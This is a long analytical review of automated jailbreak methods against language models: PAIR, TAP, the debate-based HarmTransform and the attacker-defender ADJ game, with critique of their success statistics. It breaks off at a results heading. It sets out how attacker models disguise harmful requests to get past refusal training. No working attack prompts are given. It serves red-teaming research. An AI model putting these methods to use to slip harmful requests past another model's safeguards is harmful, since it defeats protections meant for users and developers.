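# Multi-agent debate as a method for generating adversarial prompts against language models

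## What is an adversarial prompt, and how does a single attacker model search for one?

An adversarial prompt is an input designed to make a language model do what its training or its operator meant to prevent. The best-known kind is the jailbreak, which gets a safety-trained model to answer a request it should refuse. Developers and outside researchers write such prompts to find a model's weaknesses before others do, a practice called red teaming. At first, people mostly wrote the prompts by hand. Since 2023, researchers have also used language models to write them, with either one model revising its own attempts or several models debating how to word the request. The second method is called multi-agent debate, and its merits are hard to assess without knowing how well one model does alone.

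### Safety training and refusal

A language model trained only on internet text will continue almost any text, harmful or not. Developers therefore train it further, often by reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People compare or rate the model's answers, and the developer adjusts the model towards the answers they prefer. For a harmful request, the preferred answer is a refusal. *Tree of Attacks* (Mehrotra, Zampetakis and colleagues, 2023) reports that this took a great deal of human work for early versions of GPT-4, with experts from various fields writing prompts by hand to expose the model's failures. Operators can also add a system prompt (standing instructions that the model reads before the user's message) and a guardrail (a separate filter that blocks undesirable output).

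The model generalises from examples rather than checking a list of forbidden requests, and it may refuse a blunt request yet answer the same request in other words. In *HarmTransform*, Zhu (2025) argues that refusal training has concentrated on overtly harmful requests and largely overlooked disguised ones. This is his reading of the literature, not a measurement, but the results of the attacks described below would be hard to explain if refusal did not depend heavily on wording.

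Rewording can also change what the prompt asks for. Mehrotra and colleagues give the example of a request for how to cut down a stop sign. If the rewritten version asks how to repair a fallen one, the target will answer, but the attacker gains nothing. An attack therefore has to get past the refusal and still ask for the original thing, a requirement known as intent preservation.

### Attacker, target and judge

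An automated search needs an attacker model to write the prompts, a target model to answer them, and a judge to decide whether each answer counts as a jailbreak. The judge may be a large language model, a smaller classifier or a fixed rule. Chao, Robey and colleagues (2023), in *Jailbreaking Black Box Large Language Models in Twenty Queries*, define the problem as finding a prompt *P* such that JUDGE(*P*, *R*) = 1, where *R* is a reply the target generates to *P*. The reply is sampled at random, so the same prompt can produce different replies.

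Solving this requires only black-box access, the ability to send inputs and read outputs. A white-box attacker can also use the target's parameters. The standard white-box comparison in this literature is GCG, a 2023 method that optimises the individual tokens (word fragments) of the input. It made around 256,000 queries per request in Chao and colleagues' comparison, and its prompts often contain strings that mean nothing to a human reader, which makes them easy to detect. A filter that rejects text to which a language model assigns low probability cut GCG's success rate on the open model Vicuna from 56% to 3%. The same filter reduced the success rate of the readable prompts from Chao and colleagues' own method only from 88% to 81%.

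Those percentages are attack success rates, meaning the share of test requests on which the judge counts an attack as successful. Suppose the attacker sends ten prompts for each of 50 harmful requests. If 30 of the requests yield at least one jailbreak, the attack success rate is 30/50, or 60%. But if exactly one prompt in ten worked on each of those 30 requests, the success rate per prompt in the same experiment is only 30/500, or 6%.

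More tries also raise the success rate, even if the attacker doesn't improve. If each prompt has an independent 3% chance of working, the attacker succeeds on 3% of requests with one try per request and on about 94% with ninety tries (1 − 0.97⁹⁰). A success rate therefore means little without the method's budget, which is the number of model calls, tokens and queries to the target it may use. Researchers also disagree about what should count as a success.

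### PAIR: one attacker revising its own prompts

Prompt Automatic Iterative Refinement (PAIR), introduced by Chao and colleagues, is the simplest single-attacker loop. The attacker model receives the harmful request as its objective and writes a candidate prompt. The target replies, and the judge scores the prompt and reply together. If the judge finds no jailbreak, the prompt, reply and score go into the attacker's conversation history, and the attacker writes a new candidate along with an assessment of how it compares with the earlier ones. The target answers each candidate with no history of the earlier ones.

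One run of this loop is called a stream. The researchers ran 30 streams per request and stopped each after three rounds, for a maximum of 90 queries to the target. They found that most jailbreaks came on the first or second query of a stream, with diminishing returns after that, which suggests that starting a new stream was usually more useful than another revision. Past fifty rounds, performance dropped because the attacker got stuck repeating itself.

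PAIR was first tested on JailbreakBench, a public collection of 100 harmful requests in ten categories. With the open model Mixtral as attacker and Meta's classifier Llama Guard as judge, it succeeded on 88% of requests against Vicuna, 73% against Gemini Pro, 51% against GPT-3.5 and 48% against GPT-4. The success rate was only 4% against Llama-2, and 3% and 0% against two early Claude models. The researchers attributed these low rates to the models' extensive safety training.

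They also reported that successful attacks on GPT-4 took an average of 23.7 queries, which excludes the failures. If each of the 52 failed requests used all 90 of its queries, the attacker made about 120 queries for every jailbreak it found. That is still far fewer than GCG's 256,000, and the researchers estimated that an attack on Vicuna cost about three cents.

### TAP: branching and pruning

Tree of Attacks with Pruning (TAP), by Mehrotra and colleagues, keeps PAIR's roles but has the attacker write four variations of each kept prompt at every step instead of one. An evaluator model first discards the variations that have drifted from the original request, and only the rest go to the target. The evaluator then scores the target's replies from 1 to 10, and only a 10 counts as a jailbreak. If no reply scores 10, TAP keeps the ten highest-scoring prompts for the next step, up to a limit of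 ten steps. PAIR is the special case of TAP with one variation per step and no discarding.

The main test used 50 requests from AdvBench, an earlier benchmark. Both methods used Vicuna as the attacker and GPT-4 as the evaluator. PAIR ran with many short streams, as its designers recommend.

| Target | PAIR: success | PAIR: mean queries | TAP: success | TAP: mean queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 60% | 39.6 | 90% | 28.8 |
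| GPT-4 Turbo | 44% | 47.1 | 84% | 22.5 |
| GPT-4o | 78% | 40.3 | 94% | 16.2 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 24% | 55.0 | 60% | 116.2 |
| Llama-2 7B | 0% | 60.0 | 4% | 66.4 |

On the three GPT-4 models, TAP succeeded more often with fewer queries. On Claude 3 Opus it also succeeded more often, but it needed more than twice as many queries. Mehrotra and colleagues report similar results on a second set of 123 requests, which they kept aside until they had finished designing the method. However, an uncensored model had generated those requests as variants of the first 50, so they provide a less independent check than 123 unrelated requests would.

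Their ablation, which removed one component at a time, is more informative about debate. Against GPT-4 Turbo, full TAP reached a success rate of 84%. Without branching, which tries several wordings at once, it reached 48%, even though the researchers ran that version forty times per request and counted a success if any run worked. Without the off-topic check, it reached 72% and needed an average of 55.4 queries instead of 22.5. The researchers suggest that part of this loss occurs because off-topic prompts can fill all ten surviving places and push out prompts that still ask for the harmful thing. Branching thus accounted for most of TAP's advantage in success rate, and the outside check for off-topic prompts accounted for most of the reduction in queries.

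Developers have since replaced the commercial models in both sets of experiments, so the figures are best read as historical. PAIR remains in use. Feffer, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions*, ran it against five open-weight models, the largest of them GLM-5.2, to see how the wording of red-teaming instructions changes the outcome. Pooled across the targets, 16% to 18% of attacks succeeded, depending on how precisely the instructions named the risk. Attacks succeeded less often against a proprietary frontier model, which they do not name. These rates are not directly comparable with those in the table above because Feffer and colleagues counted attack prompts rather than requests, accepted a score of 6 out of 10 as a success, and used a small attacker model. They chose PAIR because its simple, reproducible loop let them isolate the effect of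 the instructions, and they describe it as neither the weakest method available nor one of the strongest.

### Where multi-agent debate comes from

Debate between language models began as a way to get better answers. In *Improving Factuality and Reasoning in Language Models through Multiagent Debate*, Du, Li and colleagues (2023) had several copies of one model answer a question independently. Each copy then read the others' answers and revised its own over multiple rounds. With three copies and two rounds, debate reached 81.8% accuracy on arithmetic problems, compared with 67.0% for a single copy, 72.1% for a copy that reflected on its own answer, and 69.0% for a majority vote without discussion. In some cases every copy started out wrong and the group still reached the right answer, which a majority vote could not have done. On grade-school mathematics, debate beat voting by only four points,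 85.0% to 81.0%, with margins of error nearly that wide.

Liang and colleagues (2023), in *Encouraging Divergent Thinking in Large Language Models through Multi-Agent Debate*, used a setup closer to a formal debate. One debater takes a position, a second is told to disagree, and a judge decides when to stop and what the answer is. (The judge in PAIR instead decides whether an attack worked.) They wanted to address a failure they named degeneration of thought, in which a model that has settled on an answer tends to confirm it on reflection, whether or not it is right. One of their examples asks how many times a small circle turns as it rolls once around the outside of a circle with three times its radius. The correct answer is four, which the debating pair reached, but the model working alone answered three and, after reflecting, said it was confident and kept that answer. On 200 such counter-intuitive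 questions, GPT-3.5 scored 26.0% alone, 27.5% with self-reflection and 37.0% with debate. GPT-4 scored 51.0% alone, so debate closed less than half the gap between the two models.

Multi-agent debate commonly has three stages, which *MADBench* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) calls propose, debate and decide. First, each agent gives an initial response to the task. In each debate round, it reads the other agents' responses from the previous round and revises its own. Finally, an aggregator reads the final responses and produces one output. When the output is an attack prompt, the aggregator is the synthesiser, which picks one of the candidates or writes a new prompt from the discussion.

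Liang and colleagues abbreviate multi-agent debate to MAD. The abbreviation has caused some confusion, because a "MAD attack" can mean either an attack that debating models write or an attack on the debate itself. This report covers the first kind. In Zhu's HarmTransform, for example, models debate how to disguise a harmful request, and the target is a model outside the debate. *MAD-Spear* (Cui and Du, 2025) describes the second kind, in which the attacker compromises a few agents in a question-answering system so that wrong answers spread to the rest. Liu and colleagues' benchmark also concerns the second kind, and measures how well debating systems withstand attack.

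### Why debate might help an attacker

The argument for extending debate from arithmetic to red teaming is that other agents might make up for a single attacker's weaknesses. Several debaters may propose wordings that one model would not try. A critic that did not write the prompt may detect that it still looks suspicious or no longer makes the original request. A debater that did not propose the first idea may abandon it sooner, whereas PAIR's attacker ends up repeating itself after enough rounds. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) makes a similar point about reasoning tasks, where self-reflection can reinforce confidence in a wrong direction and another agent can push away from it.

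Each of these reasons is weaker than it looks, though. Liang and colleagues measured more variety in debate than in self-reflection (49.7 against 19.3 on a scale of how little two translations overlap), but some of the difference came from how they set up the comparison. For debate they compared the two opposing sides, one of which was told to disagree, while for self-reflection they compared a model's first answer with its own revision. Liu, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *Breaking Mental Set to Improve Reasoning through Diverse Multi-Agent Debate*, observe that debaters with different personas often still use the same reasoning methods. Du and colleagues found that their agents were rather agreeable, and got better answers from prompts that made them more stubborn. Agreement is useful when there is one correct answer, but it could hinder an attacker that needs many different wordings to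 try.

Degeneration of thought is also a diagnosis of models whose only feedback is their own, whereas PAIR's attacker gets feedback from both the target and a judge after every attempt. A debate that ends before anyone queries the target has less outside information than PAIR, however much the debaters criticise each other. TAP's branching already produces varied proposals, and its evaluator gives a second opinion on each. Debate would therefore need to beat a single attacker that branches and prunes on the same budget, which is much harder than beating one model that reflects on its own work.

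## How do several attacker models argue their way to one rewritten request?

Zhu published HarmTransform, a system in which several copies of one model discuss how to disguise a harmful request, in December 2025. Another copy summarises what they agree on, and one more writes the new request. Zhu built the system to produce training data for safer models, and presents it as the first debate framework for this task. He also tested the system without the debate, which makes it possible to measure how much the debate contributed.

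### From opening statements to a final request

Each of the *M* debaters receives the original request and a persona drawn at random from a list of ten. Every persona is someone whose work or past involves crime or security, such as a forensic psychologist. The debaters all have the same objective, so none is assigned to disagree, unlike the second debater in Liang and colleagues' version of debate.

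In the opening round, each debater states how it would reword the request, without seeing the others' statements. *N* rounds of debate follow. In each, every debater reads the others' statements from the previous round and writes a response, which may criticise those statements, refine them or propose something different. Debaters can't see anything older than the previous round.

The debaters argue about approaches rather than writing competing versions of the request, so the debate ends without a finished candidate. A summariser then reads the whole transcript and extracts the main points of agreement. A generator uses this summary and the original request to write one new request. The summariser and the generator form the synthesiser.

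This design determines the number of model calls. Each of the *M* debaters is called once in the opening round and once in each of the *N* later rounds, and the summariser and the generator add one call each, for a total of *M*(*N* + 1) + 2. Zhu's main experiment used three debaters and one round of debate, so each new request took 3 × 2 + 2 = 8 calls, compared with one call when a single model rewrites the request directly. Adding a debater to this setup adds two calls, and adding a round adds three. The count excludes the target and the judges, which run only after the generator has finished.

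Some of these calls are much longer than others. A debater's input stays about the same length however long the debate lasts, because it includes only the previous round's statements. It grows with the number of debaters, since each one receives *M* − 1 statements per round. Across all debaters, that is 6 statements per round with three debaters and 30 with six. Cui and Du describe a way to reduce this number, called Sparse MAD, in which each agent receives the answers of only some of the others. The summariser's input grows with both the number of debaters and the number of rounds, because it receives all *M*(*N* + 1) statements. That is 6 in the main experiment and 12 with either six debaters and one round or three debaters and three rounds.

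This design limits the variety that debate might offer an attacker, because the debaters are copies of the same model with different personas and the summariser keeps only what they agree on. If one debater proposes an unusual approach and the others ignore it, the generator may never receive it, even if it would have worked. Unlike PAIR's attacker, the debaters also have no evidence about the target, so a debater that objects to a proposal as too conspicuous is making a guess that the debate doesn't test. The guess may be a good one if the target resembles the debaters.

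### Writing a new request or picking one

The obvious alternative is for each debater to write a complete candidate and for the system to pick the best. *JailBound* (2026), which involves no debate, gives a general formula for such a choice. For a request with *K* candidate attacks *a*¹ to *aᴷ*, the attacker picks

*a*\* = argmax *F*(*M*ₜ, *aᵏ*, *rᵏ*),

where *M*ₜ is the target, *rᵏ* is its reply to candidate *aᵏ*, and *F* scores how effectively the candidate drives the target towards unsafe behaviour. "Argmax" simply means the candidate with the highest score. *JailBound* calls this an idealised criterion, and the formula makes the cost plain. The score depends on the target's reply, so the attacker has to query the target *K* times before choosing. HarmTransform sends the target one request, at the very end.

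An attacker that wants to pick the best candidate without querying the target needs another way to compare candidates, and a debate could provide one. *Tournament of Prompts* (2025) does this for ordinary prompts, with no attack involved. Its method, DEEVO, uses a debate to pick a winner between two prompts, then updates their Elo ratings, as in chess. If the prompts have ratings *r*₁ and *r*₂, the first prompt's expected score is 1/(1 + 10^((*r*₂ − *r*₁)/400)). After the debate, its rating changes by *K*(*s* − *e*), where *e* is the expected score, *s* is 1 for a win and 0 for a loss, and *K* is a constant that sets the size of the update. With *K* = 32, a prompt gains 16 points for beating an equally rated rival and about 24 for beating one rated 200 points higher. Highly rated prompts survive into the next generation alongside new ones bred from earlier prompts, so the method alternates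 between picking and synthesising.

DEEVO is attractive because it needs no correct answers or hand-made scoring function. For an attacker, though, the ratings would track which prompt wins arguments among the debaters, and the target might answer a different one.

Picking the best candidate is also harder for a judge than it may seem. *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (2026) gives the example of four candidate answers with true qualities of 0.90, 0.70, 0.69 and 0.68. A judge that swaps the top two gets most of the ordering right but picks an answer 0.20 worse than the best. Good average agreement with the true qualities is therefore weak evidence that a judge can choose well among candidates for one request.

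Synthesis avoids that decision, but it produces new text that has not been checked. *Learning Generative Selection for Best-of-N* (2026) points out, for reasoning tasks, that a system can check a fixed set of candidates in advance, whereas a synthesised answer typically needs checking again. It also cites an earlier finding that synthesised answers are often copies of one of the inputs, in which case synthesis amounts to selection. HarmTransform's debaters supply approaches rather than finished requests, so its generator has less to copy. But even if the debaters keep to the original purpose, the generator can lose it in the last step, and no component checks the result before it goes out.

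No published attack seems to combine debate among attackers with picking a winning candidate, though some names suggest otherwise. *SoK* (Mia, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey that classifies 116 jailbreak attacks, lists one called MAD. This is the attack described in *Amplified Vulnerabilities* (Qi, Zou and colleagues, 2025), and it targets systems that use debate to answer questions. In *MAD-MAX* (2025), an automated red-teaming method, "MAD" stands for "Modular And Diverse". HarmTransform's synthesis is therefore the main evidence on how attackers might turn a debate into one request, and no experiment has compared it with picking a winning candidate.

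### What the experiment measured

Zhu tested HarmTransform on the first 100 of over 10,000 harmful requests in Safe-RLHF, a dataset for safety training. DeepSeek-V3 was used for the debaters, the summariser, the generator and the judges. Zhu calls the target only "a testing LLM", so it may also have been DeepSeek-V3. If so, the debaters had an unusually good basis for guessing what the target would refuse, and the results might not carry over to a target from another developer.

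The experiment used two scores. Preservation is the share of rewritten requests that still ask for what the original asked for, according to a judge that reads both versions. Effectiveness is the share of rewritten requests that keep the harmful intent and that the target doesn't refuse. The system writes one new request for each original, so these are single-attempt success rates, unlike PAIR's, which allow up to 90 queries.

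Zhu compared HarmTransform with three simpler methods. In the first, one model rewrites the request in a single step. In the second, one model rewrites the request and then reflects on its work once. The third is HarmTransform without the debate, so the generator works from the opening statements alone. The last column of the table below is effectiveness divided by preservation, which gives the share of intent-preserving requests that the target answered. Zhu's results don't include this column.

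| Method | Preservation | Effectiveness | Answered, among those that kept the intent |
|---|---|---|---|
| One model | 0.77 | 0.24 | 0.31 |
| One model with self-reflection | 0.37 | 0.18 | 0.49 |
| Opening statements only | 0.73 | 0.22 | 0.30 |
| Full debate | 0.73 | 0.36 | 0.49 |

The division is valid only if effectiveness counts successes out of all 100 requests. The formula in Zhu's paper does this, but the surrounding text could also mean that he excluded requests that had lost their intent. The published figures favour the formula. If one model kept the intent in 77 requests, 18 successes out of 77 would round to 0.23 and 19 to 0.25, so no number of successes gives the published 0.24. Similarly, for self-reflection, 6 out of 37 rounds to 0.16 and 7 to 0.19, but the published figure is 0.18. Unless Zhu averaged over several runs, which he doesn't mention, the denominator must be 100.

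The last column helps explain why self-reflection has the worst effectiveness of the four methods. Reflection lost the request's intent in 63 cases out of 100, but the target answered about half of the requests that kept their intent, about the same share as after a full debate. Debate's advantage over reflection therefore comes almost entirely from keeping the request on topic, while its advantage over a single rewrite comes from getting past the refusal.

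This evidence is limited. The 0.49 for reflection comes from only 37 requests, with a 95% interval of about 0.33 to 0.64. Those requests may also have been unusually easy to disguise without changing their meaning, in which case reflection would have looked less effective on the 73 requests that survived the debate. Zhu's appendix includes the instructions for HarmTransform's components, which strongly emphasize keeping the original purpose, but it omits those for the reflecting model. If the reflecting model had no equally firm reminder, some of the gap in preservation comes from the instructions rather than from debate.

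The judge reads the original request alongside the new version and is instructed to look for a purpose that the new wording may hide, while the target reads only the new version. The judge may therefore find harmful intent in a request that most readers would consider innocent, in which case a target that answers it hasn't really failed. The same model, DeepSeek-V3, also wrote the text and judged it.

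Zhu leaves out a more basic comparison: how many of the 100 original requests the target would have answered without any rewriting. If it would have refused them all, a single rewrite gained 24 successes and the debate gained 36. If it would have answered 20 anyway, the net gains were only 4 and 16. The debate leads by 12 in both cases, but its gain is one and a half times that of a single rewrite in the first and four times in the second.

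### Could the gain be chance?

Zhu highlights that full debate succeeded on 12 more requests than a single rewrite. With 100 requests per method, a gap of that size could plausibly be luck. For two independent samples, the standard error of the difference is the square root of (0.36 × 0.64 + 0.24 × 0.76)/100, or about 0.064. That gives a 95% interval from about −0.01 to 0.25, so the data are compatible with no gain and with a gain twice the observed one.

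The same calculation gives 0.02 to 0.26 for debate against opening statements alone, which is the comparison that isolates the debate and barely excludes zero. It gives 0.06 to 0.30 for debate against self-reflection. These intervals may be a little too narrow. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Position*, simulated model evaluations with known true success rates and found that the usual formula's 95% intervals for a single rate contained the true rate only 92.5% of the time with 100 questions. They recommend alternatives such as the Wilson interval. A Wilson-based method gives −0.01 to 0.24 for the gap between debate and a single rewrite, so the choice of formula makes little difference here.

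The assumption of independent samples matters more, because the samples weren't independent. Every method rewrote the same 100 requests, and some requests are presumably easier for every method to disguise. Bowyer and colleagues describe the paired analysis for such data, which uses the difference between methods on each request. That requires results for individual requests, but Zhu published only totals.

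The totals limit what a paired analysis could find. At one extreme, debate succeeded on all 24 requests that the single model managed, plus 12 more. The interval would be about 0.06 to 0.18, and chance would be a poor explanation for the difference. At the other extreme, the two methods succeeded on entirely different requests, and the interval would be −0.03 to 0.27. The actual interval is probably somewhere between these two, and a list of 100 outcomes per method would be enough to calculate it.

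Even a paired analysis would not account for the randomness in how models sample their output. A second run of HarmTransform on the same 100 requests would produce different debates and a different score. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) separates this prediction noise from data noise, which comes from the choice of questions. On MATH500, a set of mathematics problems, the data noise in comparisons between different final models was typically less than half the prediction noise. If jailbreak tests behave similarly, running each method several times on the same requests would reduce uncertainty more than collecting new requests.

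Zhu's case study comes closer to a paired test of debate itself. He drew 50 harmful requests at random and ran one three-agent debate on each. From each debate he generated two new requests, one from the opening statements and one from the discussion after the first round. Both versions shared the same personas and opening statements, so the round of debate was the only planned difference between them. The outcome was the same in 36 cases. In 8 cases only the version with debate got past the target, and in 6 only the version without it did.

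An 8 to 6 split is very weak evidence. If debate made no difference on average, and each of the 14 cases was as likely to go one way as the other, a split at least that uneven would occur 79% of the time. The net gain is 2 requests in 50, or 4 percentage points, while the same comparison in the main experiment gave a gain of 14 points. The two results are compatible, because the interval around the 4 points runs from about −11 to 19. But the better-controlled comparison gave the smaller effect, so the headline figure of 0.36 deserves some caution.

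### More debaters and more rounds

If debate works by exposing a proposal to criticism, more debaters or more rounds might help. Zhu varied each separately. With one round and three to six debaters, effectiveness stayed roughly level, while preservation was highest, at 0.86, with six debaters. That gain may be real, but the best of four noisy results tends to look better than it is. If effectiveness was still near 0.36 with six debaters, the target answered about 42% of the requests that kept their intent, down from 49%. The extra debaters would then have kept the request closer to its original meaning but made it easier to recognise.

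With three debaters, effectiveness was highest after one round and then levelled off or fell. The main experiment also used one round. If Zhu chose that setting because it scored best on these 100 requests, the 0.36 is somewhat inflated, for the same reason as the 0.86. Unlike TAP, HarmTransform has not been tested on a held-back set of requests.

Zhu suggests that longer debates produce too much redundant material for the summariser to handle. The reading load calculated earlier allows a weak test of this idea. The summariser receives 12 statements both with six debaters and one round and with three debaters and three rounds. If the volume of text were the whole problem, adding debaters should have hurt as much as adding rounds, and it didn't. The measurements are too noisy to rule out Zhu's explanation, but something about the later rounds themselves seems to be the problem.

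Debates about ordinary questions show a similar pattern. *Debate or Vote* (2025) measured accuracy over five rounds of debate between small models on seven tasks. With Qwen2.5-7B agents, accuracy barely moved on four tasks and fell on the other three, from 54% to 49% on arithmetic, from 77% to 73% on grade-school mathematics, and from 49% to 40% on formal logic. The paper describes debate as a martingale, a process in which the expected value after the next step equals the current value. On this view, agents who change their minds move towards the wrong answer about as often as towards the right one, so further rounds bring no improvement on average. The falls on the three tasks look worse than this account predicts, since it implies no average decline either.

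The comparison with HarmTransform is loose because an attack has no correct answer for the debaters to reason toward. Still, the martingale account fits the case study rather well. One round of debate changed the outcome for 14 of 50 requests, with almost equal numbers of changes in each direction.

*Stay Focused* (Becker, Kaesberg and colleagues, 2025) explains more specifically what goes wrong in later rounds. Its setup resembles HarmTransform's in that three agents with expert personas debated and each could see only one previous turn, but its agents voted on a solution after every turn and debated for seven turns. In 99% of cases the agents first agreed within two turns, and after that they often repeated one another or proposed small changes that made the solution worse. HarmTransform's debaters have also each had two turns after an opening round and one round of debate. If they agree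 as quickly, a third turn gives them little to do except make small changes.

### How debate spoils a request

Zhu's case study also covers the 14 cases where debate changed the outcome. In the successful ones, debaters did what a critic is supposed to do by noticing conspicuous wording that others had left in, or by rewording the request in a more neutral and professional tone.

The failures had opposite causes. Sometimes each debater added detail or context to make the request more convincing, which made its purpose easier to see. In other cases the debaters reworked the disguise so much that they removed the context that had made the request look innocent, or left the aim of avoiding detection visible in the text. Zhu concludes that debate can swing between too much detail and too much abstraction.

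These explanations are plausible, but the evidence for them is thin. They come from a language model that was given the full debate for each case and asked to name the main reason for the outcome and the turning point in the discussion. A model with that task will name a reason whether or not there is one, and some of these 14 outcomes could have changed because the generator or the target sampled different words. It is also hard to use the reasons to predict, before querying the target, which debates will succeed. Making a request look legitimate counts as a cause of success in some cases, while in Zhu's sample analysis too much effort to justify the request counts as a cause of failure.

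Becker and colleagues had eight people examine excerpts from 170 debates in which performance had fallen. The most common problem was a lack of progress, in 60 cases, followed by low-quality feedback in 45 and a lack of clarity in 43, a category that includes overanalysis and insignificant changes. In 35 cases the agents strayed from the topic or ignored the instructions. The researchers think personas may contribute to this, because an agent can put its character's preferences above the task. The annotators found none of the listed problems in 29 excerpts. Human annotators therefore identified both overanalysis and straying from the task in debates about harmless subjects.

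The second danger Zhu names is that the debaters drift away from the original request. Becker and colleagues measured a related kind of drift by scoring the solution after each turn. They count a debate as having drifted if the changes in score between turns add up to a loss. By this measure, between 75% and 89% of debates on generative tasks drifted at some point, compared with 7% to 21% on their other tasks. Paraphrasing, the task most like rewording a request, had the highest rate at 89%, and only a fifth of those debates recovered. Part of the gap between tasks comes from the scoring, since the similarity scores used for generated text can fall with any small change in wording, while a multiple-choice score falls only when the answer changes from right to wrong. A paraphrase that scores worse may also still mean the same thing.

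In HarmTransform, the drift seems to have little to do with the debate. Intent preservation was 0.73 both after a full debate and with the opening statements alone. The single model, at 0.77, did about as well given the sample size. Roughly a quarter of the rewritten requests lost their intent with each method, so the more likely cause is trying to disguise a request. A debate may still go off topic in individual cases, but the averages don't suggest that one round of arguing makes this more common.

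Zhu proposes that a person or an automatic monitor watch the debate and correct it when it strays. Becker and colleagues built an automatic detector to flag when their debates had made an answer worse. On a set of difficult multiple-choice questions, only 15% of its alarms were correct, and it missed 43% of the real cases. Its task was hard, however, because it had to work without access to the right answers. A monitor for HarmTransform would have the original request to compare with, as TAP's evaluator does.

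## What changes when one debater plays the defender?

The debaters in HarmTransform all work towards the same disguise and get no information about the target until the debate is over. In *Automatic Dialectic Jailbreak* (ADJ) by Yu, Zhou and colleagues (2026), by contrast, one model attacks, another defends, and copies of the target test both sides' proposals in every round. The structure comes from Hegel's dialectic, in which a claim (the thesis) meets an objection (the antithesis), and the conflict leads to an improved claim (the synthesis).

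### A round of attack and countermeasure

At the start of each round, the attacker writes several jailbreak strategies (fifteen in the main experiments) and the prompts to carry them out. A strategy may take several turns of conversation. An unprotected copy of the target answers the prompts, and an evaluator model scores how harmful the replies are.

The defender then reads the strategies, looks for a weakness in each and writes a countermeasure. It may only write instructions for the target's system prompt, so it can't retrain the target or add a filter. A second copy of the target answers the same prompts with the countermeasure in place, and the evaluator scores those replies too. In the next round, the attacker revises its strategies using the countermeasures and both sets of scores.

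ADJ has no separate synthesiser, because the attacker does the synthesis when it revises. The two sides never have to agree, so an unusual strategy can survive if it scores well. Each of the defender's objections becomes a countermeasure, which tests the disagreement by showing whether the countermeasure stops the attack.

Testing fifteen strategies of one turn each takes 30 replies from the target per round, half of them with a countermeasure in place, whereas HarmTransform queries the target once per request.

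### What counts as winning

ADJ is a Stackelberg game, in which a leader moves first and a follower sees the move and responds. The attacker leads, so it should pick the strategy that will work best after the defender responds. A strategy that works on an unprotected target but fails against a simple countermeasure is therefore worth less to the attacker than one that still works against the countermeasure.

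Let *aₜ* be the attacker's strategies in round *t*, *dₜ* the defender's countermeasures, and *S* the evaluator's score averaged over the strategies. In simplified notation, the attacker has three objectives to maximise:

- *J*₁ = E[*S*(*aₜ*)], the harmfulness of the replies from the unprotected target;
- *J*₂ = E[*S*(*aₜ*, *dₜ*)], the harmfulness of the replies with the countermeasures in place;
- *J*₃ = E[*Q*(*aₜ*)], the quality of the attacker's language.

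E is the average over the texts the models might generate. Suppose each strategy scores 1 or 0, and 12 of the 15 work on the unprotected target but only 3 still work against their countermeasures. Then *J*₁ is 0.8 and *J*₂ is 0.2. If a revision had 10 successes on the unprotected target and 8 against countermeasures, *J*₁ would fall to 0.67 and *J*₂ would rise to 0.53. The language objective is included because training a model only to produce successful attacks can damage its ability to write coherently.

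The defender's objectives mirror the attacker's. It scores well when its countermeasures work, when the attacker's next strategies do badly even against an unprotected target, and when its own language stays coherent.

Nothing in ADJ penalises a countermeasure that makes the target refuse everything, including harmless requests. A defender that found this countermeasure would win every exchange, and the attacker would learn almost nothing from it. *Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models* (2025) describes a related game that avoids this problem. One model plays both attacker and defender, and the attacker rewrites harmful requests to look innocent and harmless ones to look suspicious, so the defender can't win by refusing everything.

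### Training the debaters or keeping a record

ADJ comes in two versions. The white-box version trains the attacker and the defender between rounds by changing their parameters. (The copies of the target stay fixed, so the name refers to the debaters' parameters, not the target's.) Training makes the attacker more likely to write strategies like those that scored well. For the first objective, the direction of the update is

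∇*J*₁ = E[*S*(*aₜ*) ∇log π(*aₜ*)],

where π(*aₜ*) is the probability that the attacker writes *aₜ*, and ∇ marks the change in parameters that raises a quantity fastest.

The three objectives give three directions, *g*₁, *g*₂ and *g*₃, which may conflict. ADJ first translates them into Haar wavelets, simple step-shaped functions, because the researchers expect a common direction to be easier to find in that form. It then combines them using weights λ₁, λ₂ and λ₃ that add up to 1, chosen to make the length of λ₁*g*₁ + λ₂*g*₂ + λ₃*g*₃ as small as possible. Unless that combination is zero, a small enough step along it improves all three objectives. With two objectives, if one direction points east and the other north with equal length, the shortest combination points north-east. If they point in exactly opposite directions, the shortest combination is zero, and no step helps both. A standard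 procedure called the Armijo rule halves the step size until every objective improves by enough.

The black-box version changes no model parameters. After each round, the system saves each strategy in one record, with its prompts and score. It saves each countermeasure in another, with the strategy it countered and the resulting score. Both models receive these records before they write again. PAIR also gives its attacker its own scored history, so the new part is the record of how each strategy did against an opponent.

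### What the two theorems establish

Yu and colleagues prove two theorems about the trained version of the game. One is that an equilibrium exists, meaning a pair of models for which the defender has no response that is better on every objective, and the attacker, taking such responses into account, has no better strategy. For this theorem they make two mild assumptions, that each side's parameters lie in a closed and bounded set and that expected scores change continuously with the parameters.

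The theorem doesn't establish how often attacks succeed at that point. If the defender can refuse every prompt, the game can have an equilibrium at which every attack strategy fails against its countermeasure. A defender with three objectives may also have many responses that no other response beats on all three, possibly including one that blocks few attacks but preserves its language perfectly. The proof favors the attacker by letting it choose which of these responses it faces.

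The other theorem is that training converges, in the sense that at any point it keeps returning to, neither side can improve all its objectives at once by a small change while the other stays fixed. This differs from the equilibrium in the existence theorem because neither side anticipates the other's reply, but the paper treats the two as the same. The theorem assumes that the objectives have no infinitely steep slopes and that each side, until it has settled, always finds a direction that improves all its objectives.

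The proof also has a gap. The Armijo rule guarantees that an update improves a player's objectives as long as the opponent doesn't change. The proof treats that improvement as permanent, but the opponent's next update may undo it. In a simple game, for example, the attacker picks a number *x* to make the product *xy* small, and the defender picks *y* to make it large. The equilibrium is at *x* = *y* = 0. If the players take turns moving a small step in their own best direction, they circle that point indefinitely without converging to it.

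Even with a sound proof, the theorems would describe the game rather than a real target, which may have filters and other protections that the defender isn't allowed to use. They also don't cover the black-box version, which has no parameters to train and produced all the main results on commercial models. Existence and convergence also don't establish which side has the advantage. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of Attacks on Large Language Models via Compositional Skills* addresses that question with another idealised game, in which the attacker hides its intent by combining skills, and finds that the attacker has inherent advantages.

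### Results on seven targets

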